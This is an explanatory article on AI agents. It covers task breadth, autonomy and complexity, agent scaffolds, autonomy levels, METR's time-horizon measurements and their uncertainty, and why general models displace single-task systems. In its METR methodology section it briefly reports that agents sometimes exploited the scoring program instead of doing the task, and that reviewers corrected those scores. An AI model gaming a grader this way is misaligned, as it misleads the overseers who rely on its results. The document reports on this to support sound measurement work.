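# The trend toward AI systems that do more kinds of tasks with less supervision, and what drives it

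## Task breadth, autonomy and complexity in AI systems

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are computer programs that do work for which people would otherwise use their minds, such as recognising a face, translating a letter, steering a car or writing other programs. For most of the field's history, each system did one such job, and a person started it, read its output and decided what to do next. Now a single system can do many kinds of work. Since about 2025, companies have also sold systems that their makers call agents, which carry out one step after another for minutes or hours without a person approving each step.

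Computer scientists have used the word "agent" since the 1970s, but Lassiter and Bent's *Defining AI Agents* (2026) shows that they still mean quite different things by it. OpenAI emphasizes independence in its definition ("systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf"), while Anthropic emphasizes that a language model directs its own process and tool use. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of how customers use its models, uses a broader definition that covers any AI system with tools that let it take actions. From here on, "agent" means an AI system that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions, such as running code or using a website, and chooses each action based on what it has observed.

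*The Coasean Singularity* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of an economist looking for literature to show how more autonomous AI systems differ from ordinary software. Google Scholar returns a list of papers, and the economist refines the query, reads the papers and draws the conclusions. Deep Research, a Google product that other companies soon copied, takes a question in ordinary words, searches the web, evaluates the results, searches again and returns a report.

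### Breadth, autonomy and complexity

Descriptions of AI as becoming "more capable" often fail to distinguish between task breadth, autonomy and complexity, which can vary independently. Task breadth is the number of different kinds of task one system can do. "Multitasking", applied to AI, means this rather than doing several things at once. Autonomy is the number and importance of the decisions a system makes without a person's approval. Complexity is a property of the task. A task is more complex the longer it takes, the more its steps depend on earlier ones, and the vaguer its goal.

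*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares a complex goal to a maze, which gets harder with the distance to the exit and the number of choices at each junction. Some goals also conflict, as when a search drone must cover the most ground using the least energy. Switching off a light is at the simple end of the range, and choosing a country's interest rate is near the complex end. Researchers usually measure a task's length by the time a skilled person would need to do it. They use this measure to derive an AI system's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes with a stated probability.

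A chess program has autonomy without breadth, because it chooses every move itself but can do nothing except play chess. Its moves have no consequences outside the game, so the definition of autonomy has to count how much decisions matter as well as how many the system makes. A chatbot with no tools is broad but not autonomous. It can discuss tax law, sonnets or a rash, but it produces only text, and a person has to act on it. A coding agent can handle complex tasks without much breadth or autonomy. Given a complaint as vague as "the site is slow on phones", it may work through hundreds of steps that depend on one another, but all of them are in software. By default, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, requires the user to approve each action.

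Kasirzadeh and Gabriel score four real systems in a similar way, on a scale from 0 to 5. They treat the weight of a system's decisions as a separate property called efficacy, which covers how much the system can change its surroundings and how much those surroundings matter.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality (breadth) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
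| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo driverless car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Although these scores are two researchers' judgements, not measurements, and both language models are now several generations old, the pattern is still useful. Breadth stays the same between ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while every other score rises by one. The Waymo car can only drive, but it scores higher than both models on autonomy.

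### How an agent works

Most current agents are built around a large language model, a neural network that takes in text (and often images) and produces only text. The software around the model, called the scaffold, turns that text into actions.

Suppose a programmer types "fix the failing login test". The scaffold sends the model this goal along with standing instructions, a list of available tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model replies with a tool call, which names a tool and its arguments, for example to open a file or run a command. The scaffold checks whether the settings allow the action, asks the user for approval if they don't, carries out the action and adds the result to the record. It then sends the model the updated record, which now includes the error message or the file, and the model produces the next call. The loop runs until the model returns a final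 answer instead of a tool call, or until the scaffold reaches a limit on time, money or number of turns.

A model can go wrong in several ways at each turn. Lassiter and Bent describe tests that score separately whether a model called a tool when it needed one, whether it picked the right tool and whether it filled in the right arguments.

The model supplies the knowledge, the planning and the choice of action, while the scaffold supplies the tools, the memory, the loop and the controls that restrain the system. In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) warn that access to a model does not guarantee a working agent, because good scaffolding takes scarce expertise. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that the same model can therefore be nearly harmless in one product and consequential in another, depending on the tools and environment a developer gives it.

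In September 2026, Anthropic published a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Early attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project. The solution was a scaffold, a platform named Prove2Me that kept a shared graph of the statements that still needed proof and those that were ready to work on. With it, dozens of agents under one researcher finished the proof in 11 days.

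*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second run, without the platform and without a researcher steering. One lead agent assigned work to 999 helpers, all running on a newer model with general-purpose tools (a command line, a file editor, version control and a shared database). They finished in 28.7 hours and produced a third as many tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes, as the first run. The comparison is too loose to show that a better model makes clever scaffolding unnecessary, because the second team was far larger and started with 47 lemmas from the first project. Plain engineering also still mattered. On a single shared machine, more than half of the 100-agent runs had to stop or restart for lack of memory, disk or processing power, so the engineers gave every agent its own virtual machine.

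### Who sets the level of autonomy

Scales of autonomy are older than AI agents. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up a ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea work, and the car industry has its own levels of driving automation. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for firms that build agents for internal use, traces this history and adopts the five levels from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025). That paper defines each level by the role that remains for the user. Its running example is a request for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, with the same model, tools and computer at every level.

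| Level | User's role | What happens with the request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research; the agent suggests search terms and summarises on demand |
| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, they divide the work, and the user can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work and asks for the user's preferences and expertise; the user can comment or pause it but not take control |
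| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone and stops only for an obstacle such as a login, or for a consequential step |
| 5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report; the user can read its logs and press an emergency off-switch |

Feng and colleagues put Microsoft Copilot at level 1 and OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, at level 2. Only the user's role changes between levels, so the level depends on more than the model. A developer can make a strong agent ask before every action or let a weak one run unattended on a simple job. A higher level is not always better, since at level 4 a bored user may approve everything without checking. Feng and colleagues think the risks of level 5 may exceed its benefits in most cases, except in sealed-off environments and for material so intricate that a person stepping in would add errors.

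Anthropic's usage data support the idea that people choose to give AI systems more autonomy. Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions switched on full automatic approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions; by 750 sessions, the figure was above 40 per cent. The longest stretches of uninterrupted work nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45, and they grew smoothly instead of jumping with each new model. Anthropic reads this as a sign that growing trust and more ambitious projects contributed, not only better models. The model's behaviour also affects how independently it works. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and Anthropic trains its models to ask when a task is ambiguous, so an agent can still keep asking questions after a deployer has turned off approvals.

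Autonomy is harder to measure independently of capability than to define that way. Feng and colleagues propose running an agent without help, then with a standby user who only approves or rejects actions, then with one who gives advice, and so on until the agent reaches a set success rate. The help it needed determines its autonomy level. This measure still depends on capability, since a better model will need less help.

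In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) score the code of an agent's scaffold instead of running the agent. They assess what actions the agent can take, how far its environment confines it, whether its interactions have a set end, when it consults a person and what records it keeps. AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents, has a setting that determines whether an agent seeks human input always, only about when to stop, or never. Of ten AutoGen applications, eight could run arbitrary code, and seven scored in the top band for working without consulting the user.

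Code inspection is inexpensive and doesn't require running a risky agent. The three raters agreed well overall (0.64 on Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance on which 1 is perfect) but poorly on what actions an agent could take (0.30), partly because developers add their own tools. Code inspection also misses interactions between the agent and the user, as Feng and colleagues point out. Cihon and colleagues leave open whether an agent that seeks approval only after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that seeks it after every mouse click.

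### From expert systems to agent teams

In the 1970s, AI researchers mostly wrote knowledge down by hand. Expert systems such as MYCIN, which Stanford researchers built to advise doctors on bacterial infections, applied several hundred if-then rules to the facts a user typed in. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon argued in 1976 that a system for manipulating symbols had all it needed for general intelligence, and classical software agents followed this idea by representing the world in symbols and reasoning about it logically. Lassiter and Bent report that it was hard to translate the real world into symbols accurately and in time, and hard to reason about real processes in that form. In 1986, Rodney Brooks argued for agents that react directly to what they sense, without a symbolic model of the world, but a purely reactive agent can handle only the situations its designers foresaw.

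Neural networks replaced hand-written rules with training on examples, but at first each network learned only one task. AlexNet, which won a 2012 image-recognition contest, could only sort photographs into a thousand categories. AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, was likewise limited to Go. Language models widened the range of tasks a single system could do. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, could translate, summarise and answer questions from an instruction or a few examples, with no separate training for each task. ChatGPT brought such a model to the general public at the end of 2022.

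Early AI chatbots answered a prompt and then stopped. In 2023 OpenAI connected ChatGPT to a web browser and a tool for running code, and in 2024 Anthropic enabled Claude 3.5 to view screenshots, move a cursor and click. Many of the most sophisticated agents of 2025 still worked in a single conversational thread, but by February 2026 Anthropic could point to multi-agent systems that operate for hours. That month Osmani (2026), in *Claude Code Swarms*, described new agent teams in Claude Code, in which a lead agent assigns research, debugging and building to teammates that work in parallel.

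In September 2026, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about fluid flow that had been open for about 90 years. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reports that the 10,000 agents took 88 hours. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's account, which says that formalizing the proof in Lean and verifying it took another 17 hours.

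Mathematics makes agent teams look somewhat more capable than they are in general. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when each can treat the others as tools, with defined requests and replies, but struggle as long-lived peers with no clear hierarchy. The Fermat team had a lead and helpers, and it could check each proof by computer.

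### The deployer's question

Most work has no such checker. Handing a task to an agent makes sense for a firm or a person only if the finished work is worth more than it costs to get. Somebody has to build the agent, or at least connect it to the right files and systems, and every run uses computing power. A person also has to check the work or accept not knowing whether it is right. Some runs fail, with consequences ranging from a wasted minute to a payment to the wrong account.

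The work doesn't have to be better than a person's to pass this test. Shahidi and colleagues expect people to use agents partly to make better decisions, and partly to make decisions of similar or even lower quality at a much lower cost. They also expect agents to take on tasks that nobody would otherwise bother with, because trying costs so little.

An AI system that does many kinds of tasks spreads its development cost over all of them. Longer tasks are usually worth more when finished, but they use more computing, leave more to check and give the agent more chances to fail. More autonomy saves human time at every step, but it also means that an early mistake may go unnoticed for hundreds of steps.

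## The growing length of tasks that AI can finish

Most of the evidence on how long a task AI can finish comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a research non-profit in Berkeley, California. Its March 2025 paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can finish, measured by how long the task takes a person. The paper found that the horizons of the best models had been doubling about every seven months since 2019, from about two seconds for GPT-2, released that year, to about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025.

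METR's chart of these results spread far beyond AI research, and people use it to make a much broader claim than the measure supports. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, they often post it to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has written instructions and a program that scores the result. One task is to look up a fact online, which takes a person a few minutes. Another is to speed up a Python program by moving its calculations to a graphics chip, which takes a specialist about eight hours.

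METR then pays skilled people, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. Each task typically gets about four attempts, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026). METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times (the nth root of n times multiplied together), which gives one very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. For 29 per cent of the tasks, METR had no usable times and relied on an expert's estimate.

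The AI then attempts the same tasks, with six independent runs per task and a limit on time and tokens for each run, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where METR tracks its results. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent exploited the scoring program instead of doing the work, and correct those scores.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve for each model. This is an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

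ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log₂(t)

Here t is the time a human needs for a task, and p is the model's chance of success on tasks of that length. A higher α means a more capable model, and a higher β means that success falls faster each time the task length doubles. The 50% horizon is the t at which p is one half. The left side of the equation is then zero, so log₂(t) = α/β. At the 80% horizon, the left side is ln 4, or about 1.39, so log₂(t) = (α − 1.39)/β.

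A hypothetical model with α = 5, β = 0.6 and time measured in minutes has a 50% horizon of about 320 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 65 minutes. It has a 70% chance of finishing a two-hour task and a 28% chance of finishing a 16-hour one. A user who wants an 80% success rate rather than 50% has to give this model tasks about a fifth as long.

The 80% horizon isn't a fully separate measurement, because there are only two numbers to fit. Thomas Kwa of METR, a main author of the 2025 paper, calls it an afterthought. Kwa also thinks no one can currently measure a 99% horizon. That would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, and if 2% of them were faulty, every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

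METR chose the logistic curve for convenience. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to a public collection of mathematical programming problems and compares the logistic curve with one on which success decays exponentially with the time a human needs. The two curves rank the models in much the same order, and neither explains why a model fails on harder problems.

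A two-hour horizon describes how hard a task an agent can do, measured by how long it takes people. The agent's own running time is different, because agents that succeed are usually several times faster than people. An agent with a two-hour horizon may not be able to do a quarter of an eight-hour job. The people METR times come to each task without background knowledge, as a new contractor would, and an employee who knows the project might need far less time. Most jobs also involve other people and goals that no program can score.

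METR's time horizon measures the length of individual tasks, not the total volume of work. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

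### From minutes in 2023 to 27 hours in 2026

METR revised its task set in January 2026. *Time Horizon 1.1* reports that the set grew from 170 to 228 tasks, and that the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR then re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, including these five.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
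| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |

The revision changed the estimates for the same models. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55 per cent, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 per cent. Because estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, the doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131, and the doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. METR attributes the difference mainly to the new tasks, which probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but METR did not run the models from before 2023 on the new task set.

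Models soon became too capable for even the larger set of tasks to measure reliably. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) noted that most of the tasks behind its original estimates had taken people eight hours or less. That month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs many tasks that the model fails, and few remained.

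Longer tasks are expensive to add. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks in the January set.

METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), on November 20, 2026. It reports that public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimization tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

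Counting doublings between two dates gives a rough check on that rate. An increase from one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026 is 4.75 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months. Starting instead from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026 gives a doubling time of nearly eight months. This is weak evidence of a slowdown, because the 12-hour and 27-hour estimates come from different task sets and the 12-hour estimate depends heavily on which tasks are included. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) found that it drops by 40 per cent without the publicly available tasks. A trend fitted to many models is better evidence than either pair of estimates.

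The trend has also been somewhat useful for prediction. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Ajeya Cotra, 2026) describes an earlier forecast that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a likely range of 15 to 40. After Opus 4.6, Cotra decided that this was too low. The 27 hours METR reported in November is close to the original forecast, although METR measured it on different tasks.

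### Tasks that need judgment

A program can't check whether a research idea was worth pursuing the way it can check whether code runs. The November update included work that programs can't check, chosen because AI research depends on it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two tests of this kind.

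In one test, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

METR rated models "clearly below the bar" on the design task a year earlier, and it now rates newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". The newer rating is hard to reconcile with the finding that no design was useful, unless a design could meet the bar without being useful. Ratings like these can't be converted into a time horizon in hours, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such work to remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the new tests, was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

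### How exact the numbers are

METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa wrote of having no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. The estimate was uncertain mainly because there were too few tasks of the right length. Only 14 tasks fell between one and four hours, the range where 2025's progress took place, according to the forum discussion *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*. Training a model on cybersecurity exercises could therefore raise its horizon without making it much better at other work.

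The human times are uncertain too. In November 2026 the blogger ErnestScribbler reanalysed them in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carrying the uncertainty in each task's length through to the final results. This widened the confidence intervals for the horizons by 14 per cent. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. If the people METR hired were faster or slower than average by as much as individuals typically differ, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

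METR's own check, by contrast, found that random noise in the task lengths probably inflates the 50% horizons of the strongest models. Correcting for it might lower them by about 30 per cent, though METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60 per cent.

The doubling time is much more robust, changing by less than 10 per cent in every variation of ErnestScribbler's reanalysis. If every task took people twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon would double, but the doubling time would stay the same. METR's tasks also range in length by a factor of about 10,000, so even a fairly large error at one end changes the slope of the trend line only slightly.

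An error that grows with task length would be more serious. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, long tasks would look shorter than they are, which would distort the doubling time. ErnestScribbler could not test whether this happened. Kwa's colleague Tom Cunningham raised a similar worry about the long tasks that no one had timed. If METR's estimates for those tasks are consistently too high or too low, METR may have misjudged how much progress accelerated in 2025.

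On other benchmarks too, the estimated length of the horizons is less certain than their rate of growth. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies METR's method to a separate set of machine-learning problems, using language models to estimate how long humans would take. Adjusting those times to match the author's estimates lowered the horizons by a factor of three to eight. After the adjustment, the doubling time was 5.7 months, with an interval of 4.4 to 6.8 months.

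### Clean tasks and ordinary work

METR's tasks are self-contained, clearly specified and automatically scored, while most paid work has none of these traits. The difference matters more now because of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and developers adjust it toward the behaviour that scores well. Any task that a program can score can also be used for this training. Kwa concedes that to avoid overestimating real-world performance, METR would have to build scored tasks that are more realistic than the AI companies' own, which is hard.

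In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress may not have sped up as much on work whose answers are harder to check. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. It has also found similar exponential trends outside software, though from very different starting levels.

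Recent data from inside AI companies give some idea of how large the gap may be. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares models' horizons on the companies' own work with those that a METR-style trend would predict for the same models. At 80% success, the predicted horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Another comparison implies that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon was about 12 minutes.

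The exact ratios are doubtful. Naam estimated the horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, instead of using METR's measurements. Critics objected to this and also suggested that some of the real tasks were impossible, which would count as AI failures however short the tasks seemed. Context may also explain part of the gap, since employees who know a project need less time than METR's newcomers for the same work. Still, OpenAI reports that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original set, so the direction of the gap is well supported. For someone deciding whether to deploy an agent, a 27-hour horizon on METR's tasks is closer to an upper limit than to a typical result.

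### Equal steps on the chart

METR's chart has a logarithmic scale, so a rise from 3 minutes to 30 looks the same as a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian tested whether the two steps are equally hard for AI. Using METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models, they replaced log₂(t) in the logistic formula with a spline, a flexible curve that can bend to fit the data. They required only that difficulty not fall as human time rose.

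The fitted curve was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, meaning that tasks of those lengths are about equally hard for AI. A model that has just become good enough for 3-minute tasks is therefore nearly good enough for 30-minute ones, so a small improvement can increase its horizon tenfold. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes a much larger improvement. When Nguyen and Fithian fitted their model to part of the data and tested it on the rest, it beat a version of METR's method on all 12 of their measures of accuracy, mostly because it gave better estimates for AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

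This matters more for interpreting the progress of 2023 and 2024 than for the latest figures, which lie well above the flat stretch. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. They also estimated each model's general ability on the tasks without converting it into human time, and after rescaling, those estimates were almost identical to METR's published horizons. METR's chart may therefore track ability well even where its labels in minutes are misleading.

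Gregory Lewis makes a broader objection in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* (2026). He argues that a benchmark can show which of two models is better but perhaps not by how much, because a small gain in score might mean a very large improvement in what a model can do, or almost none. METR tries to supply the missing unit by measuring tasks by how long they take humans. Judging by the spline analysis, this works fairly well for software tasks outside the flat stretch.

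The shape of the trend is also disputed. In February 2026 Ge and colleagues fitted METR's data with a sigmoid, a curve that rises steeply and then levels off. METR responds to such fits that it has seen no sign of growth slowing, and that early data can't show where a sigmoid will level off. If a horizon follows L / (1 + e^(−k(x − m))), where x is the date, L the ceiling and m the midpoint, then long before the midpoint it is almost exactly L · e^(−km) · e^(kx), an ordinary exponential. Doubling the ceiling and moving the midpoint later by one doubling time leaves the early part of the curve practically unchanged, so small errors in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling. The November result counts against a ceiling near the level of early 2026, but the trend could still flatten at a higher one.

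### Extending the trend from 27 hours

If the horizon is 27 hours in November 2026 and doubles every d months, then x months later it is 27 × 2^(x/d) hours. The horizon grows by a factor of about 10 each year if d is 3.6, and about 3.3 if d is 7.

| Date | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| November 2027 | about 270 hours | about 89 hours |
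| November 2028 | about 2,700 hours | about 290 hours |

METR counts a working month as 167 hours, which is 2.6 doublings from 27 hours. AI would reach that length around September 2027 at the fast rate and around June 2028 at the slow rate. METR's 2025 paper had projected 2030. An error in the starting point would matter less than an error in the rate. If 27 hours is too high by a factor of 2.3, the dates would be about four months later at the fast rate and eight months later at the slow one, whereas the task lengths projected at the two rates differ more than ninefold by November 2028.

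*METR time horizons now 10x/year*, written after the January revision, linked the recent fast growth to the rapid expansion of reinforcement learning. It predicted a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once that training took up a sizable share of the companies' computing budgets and could no longer grow so much faster than the rest of their computing. By November, METR's figures showed no such slowdown. The fast rate will last only if reinforcement learning keeps producing gains as it gets more expensive, or if another source of progress takes over.

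The doubling time may have shortened because AI is speeding up AI research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, draw on a METR estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up. If each generation of models speeds up work on the next, the doubling time for task length could stay at 3.6 months or shorten further.

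The seven-month rate would fit a future in which the boost from reinforcement learning fades and faster research doesn't make up for it. Progress could be even slower, because this rate assumes that the older sources of progress, including growth in compute, keep contributing as they have since 2019.

Both projections also depend on what happens with tasks longer than those METR has measured. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why difficulty should keep rising steadily with human time on much longer tasks. It could level off again, which would make horizons jump, or rise steeply, which would make them stall. It is also less clear what such long horizons would mean, because people usually do months-long work with others, and Kwa notes that METR's tasks involved no back-and-forth with a person. A three-year horizon might mean that an AI could do a three-year project with a manager's regular feedback,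 or with none at all. Kwa also warns that doubling the horizon does not double the amount of work AI can take over. An agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways that take a person longer to fix.

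## Why one general system replaces many single-task systems

METR's long tasks are mostly software tasks, but people use the same models for much else. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that in testing, one model helped engineers migrate software, designed three working electronic devices, solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and made substantial progress on robotics tests. Ten years earlier, each job would have needed its own system, if any system could have done it. General models have displaced many single-task systems partly because different tasks draw on the same skills and because developers can spread the cost of building one model over many uses.

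### How tasks come to share skills

A neural network stores what it has learned in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A network that sorts complaints and another that translates contracts each have their own parameters, so each has to learn English separately. A language model uses one set of parameters for all its tasks. Developers train it to predict the next token in all kinds of text, and the adjustments that help it predict a French contract also help it predict a French recipe or an English contract, an effect researchers call transfer.

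Before GPT-3, developers usually used transfer in two steps. They trained a network on a large general dataset, then fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on examples of one task. Fine-tuning needed much less data than training from scratch, but it still produced a single-task system.

GPT-3 made the second step unnecessary for many tasks. A user can put five complaints in the prompt, each labelled with the right department, then add a sixth without a label, and the model continues the pattern by labelling it. This doesn't change the model's parameters, so the same copy can then translate a letter for someone else.

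Instruction tuning often removed the need for examples too. In 2021 Google researchers trained a model with 137 billion parameters on more than 60 datasets that they had rewritten as plain-language instructions. They left one type of task out of the training at a time, such as translation, and tested the model on it. The tuned model, FLAN, beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither was given examples. Tuning had made it better at following instructions in general, including for types of task it had not been tuned on.

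DeepMind's Gato (2022) extended the approach beyond text. DeepMind turned images, words, button presses and the movements of a robot arm into tokens, and trained a single network of 1.2 billion parameters on all of them. With the same parameters, Gato could caption photographs, chat, play Atari games and stack blocks with a real arm. It reached at least half of the expert score on more than 450 of 604 tasks, which is a low standard for practical work. It also learned most of the games and simulated tasks by imitating specialised agents that DeepMind had trained first. Gato was evidence that one network could learn hundreds of tasks, but it could not yet replace the specialised systems.

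### When tasks interfere

Training on several tasks at once can also make a network worse at some of them. At each step, the training program calculates a gradient for every task, which is a list of numbers showing how the task's error would change with each parameter. It then moves the parameters in the direction that reduces the total error. For two tasks with gradients g₁ and g₂ and a small step size η, the first task's error changes by about

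ΔL₁ ≈ −η (g₁·g₁ + g₁·g₂)

The term g₁·g₁ is the progress that training on the first task alone would produce. If the two gradients point in similar directions, g₁·g₂ is positive and training on the second task speeds up learning on the first. If they conflict, g₁·g₂ is negative, and performance on the first task gets worse once g₁·g₂ outweighs g₁·g₁. With g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−3, 1), the bracket is 1 − 3 = −2, so the first task's error rises by 2η.

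Larger networks lose less performance when trained on many tasks, since they have more room to keep conflicting skills apart. Facebook researchers found in 2019 that adding languages to a model of fixed size at first helped the languages with little text, but eventually lowered performance overall. A bigger model recovered some of the loss. Similarly, in Google's work on FLAN, instruction tuning made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unseen types of task, presumably because the training tasks used up their capacity.

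A later stage of training can also damage skills from an earlier one. OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models (2022) to follow instructions in ways that people preferred. Testers liked the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter version better than those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, but the training lowered scores on some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. OpenAI reversed most of the decline by mixing some of the original training text back in.

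Sometimes tasks have too little in common to help or hurt each other. DeepMind kept four tasks out of Gato's training and then fine-tuned the model on a few demonstrations of each. The earlier training generally helped, but not on the Atari game Boxing, perhaps because its images look so different from the rest of the data.

### General models on specialists' ground

Medicine provided an early case of a general model overtaking a specialised one. Google had tuned its Med-PaLM 2 model on medical questions. In 2023 Microsoft researchers used GPT-4, which had no special medical training, to beat it on nine medical benchmarks. They changed only the prompt, for example by adding worked answers to similar questions. The benchmarks were mostly exam questions, so the result is weak evidence about treating patients, but it suggested that a stronger general model could make up for the lack of specialised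 training.

General systems have overtaken specialised ones even in tests of robot control, where specialised systems seemed likely to keep an advantage because text contains little about how to move an arm. In 2023 Google DeepMind and other laboratories pooled data from 22 types of robot, and a model trained on the pool succeeded about 50 per cent more often than the methods that laboratories had developed for their own robots. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that general language models now rank first and second in the company's index of robot-control tests, ahead of every architecture designed for robots. On the five benchmarks that Playground has followed since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80 per cent of the time rose from 25 to 43 per cent in three months. After a year without measurable progress on precision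 tasks, the best system's odds of success on them rose 21-fold. Most tasks on real robots remain unsolved, however, and the systems are still slow.

### A fixed cost spread over many uses

Economies of scope exist when making two things together costs less than making them separately. Training a leading general model costs far more than training a system for one task, but the developer pays that cost once. Each further task adds only the cost of setting up and running the model.

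Suppose a firm has 50 tasks, and automating any one of them would save $20,000 a year for five years. A single-task system costs $200,000 to build. A general model costs $5,000 to set up for each task and $2,000 a year in fees.

| Per task, over five years | Single-task system | General model |
|---|---|---|
| Building or set-up | $200,000 | $5,000 |
| Fees | none | $10,000 |
| Savings | $100,000 | $100,000 |
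| Result | loss of $100,000 | gain of $85,000 |
| Result for all 50 tasks | loss of $5 million | gain of $4.25 million |

The firm would never build the 50 single-task systems, so without the general model its employees would keep doing the work. The general model makes it worthwhile to automate tasks that no one would have automated separately. The example favors the general model, though, because it assumes the model does the work equally well and nobody has to check it. If checking and errors cost $17,000 a year per task, they would eliminate the gain.

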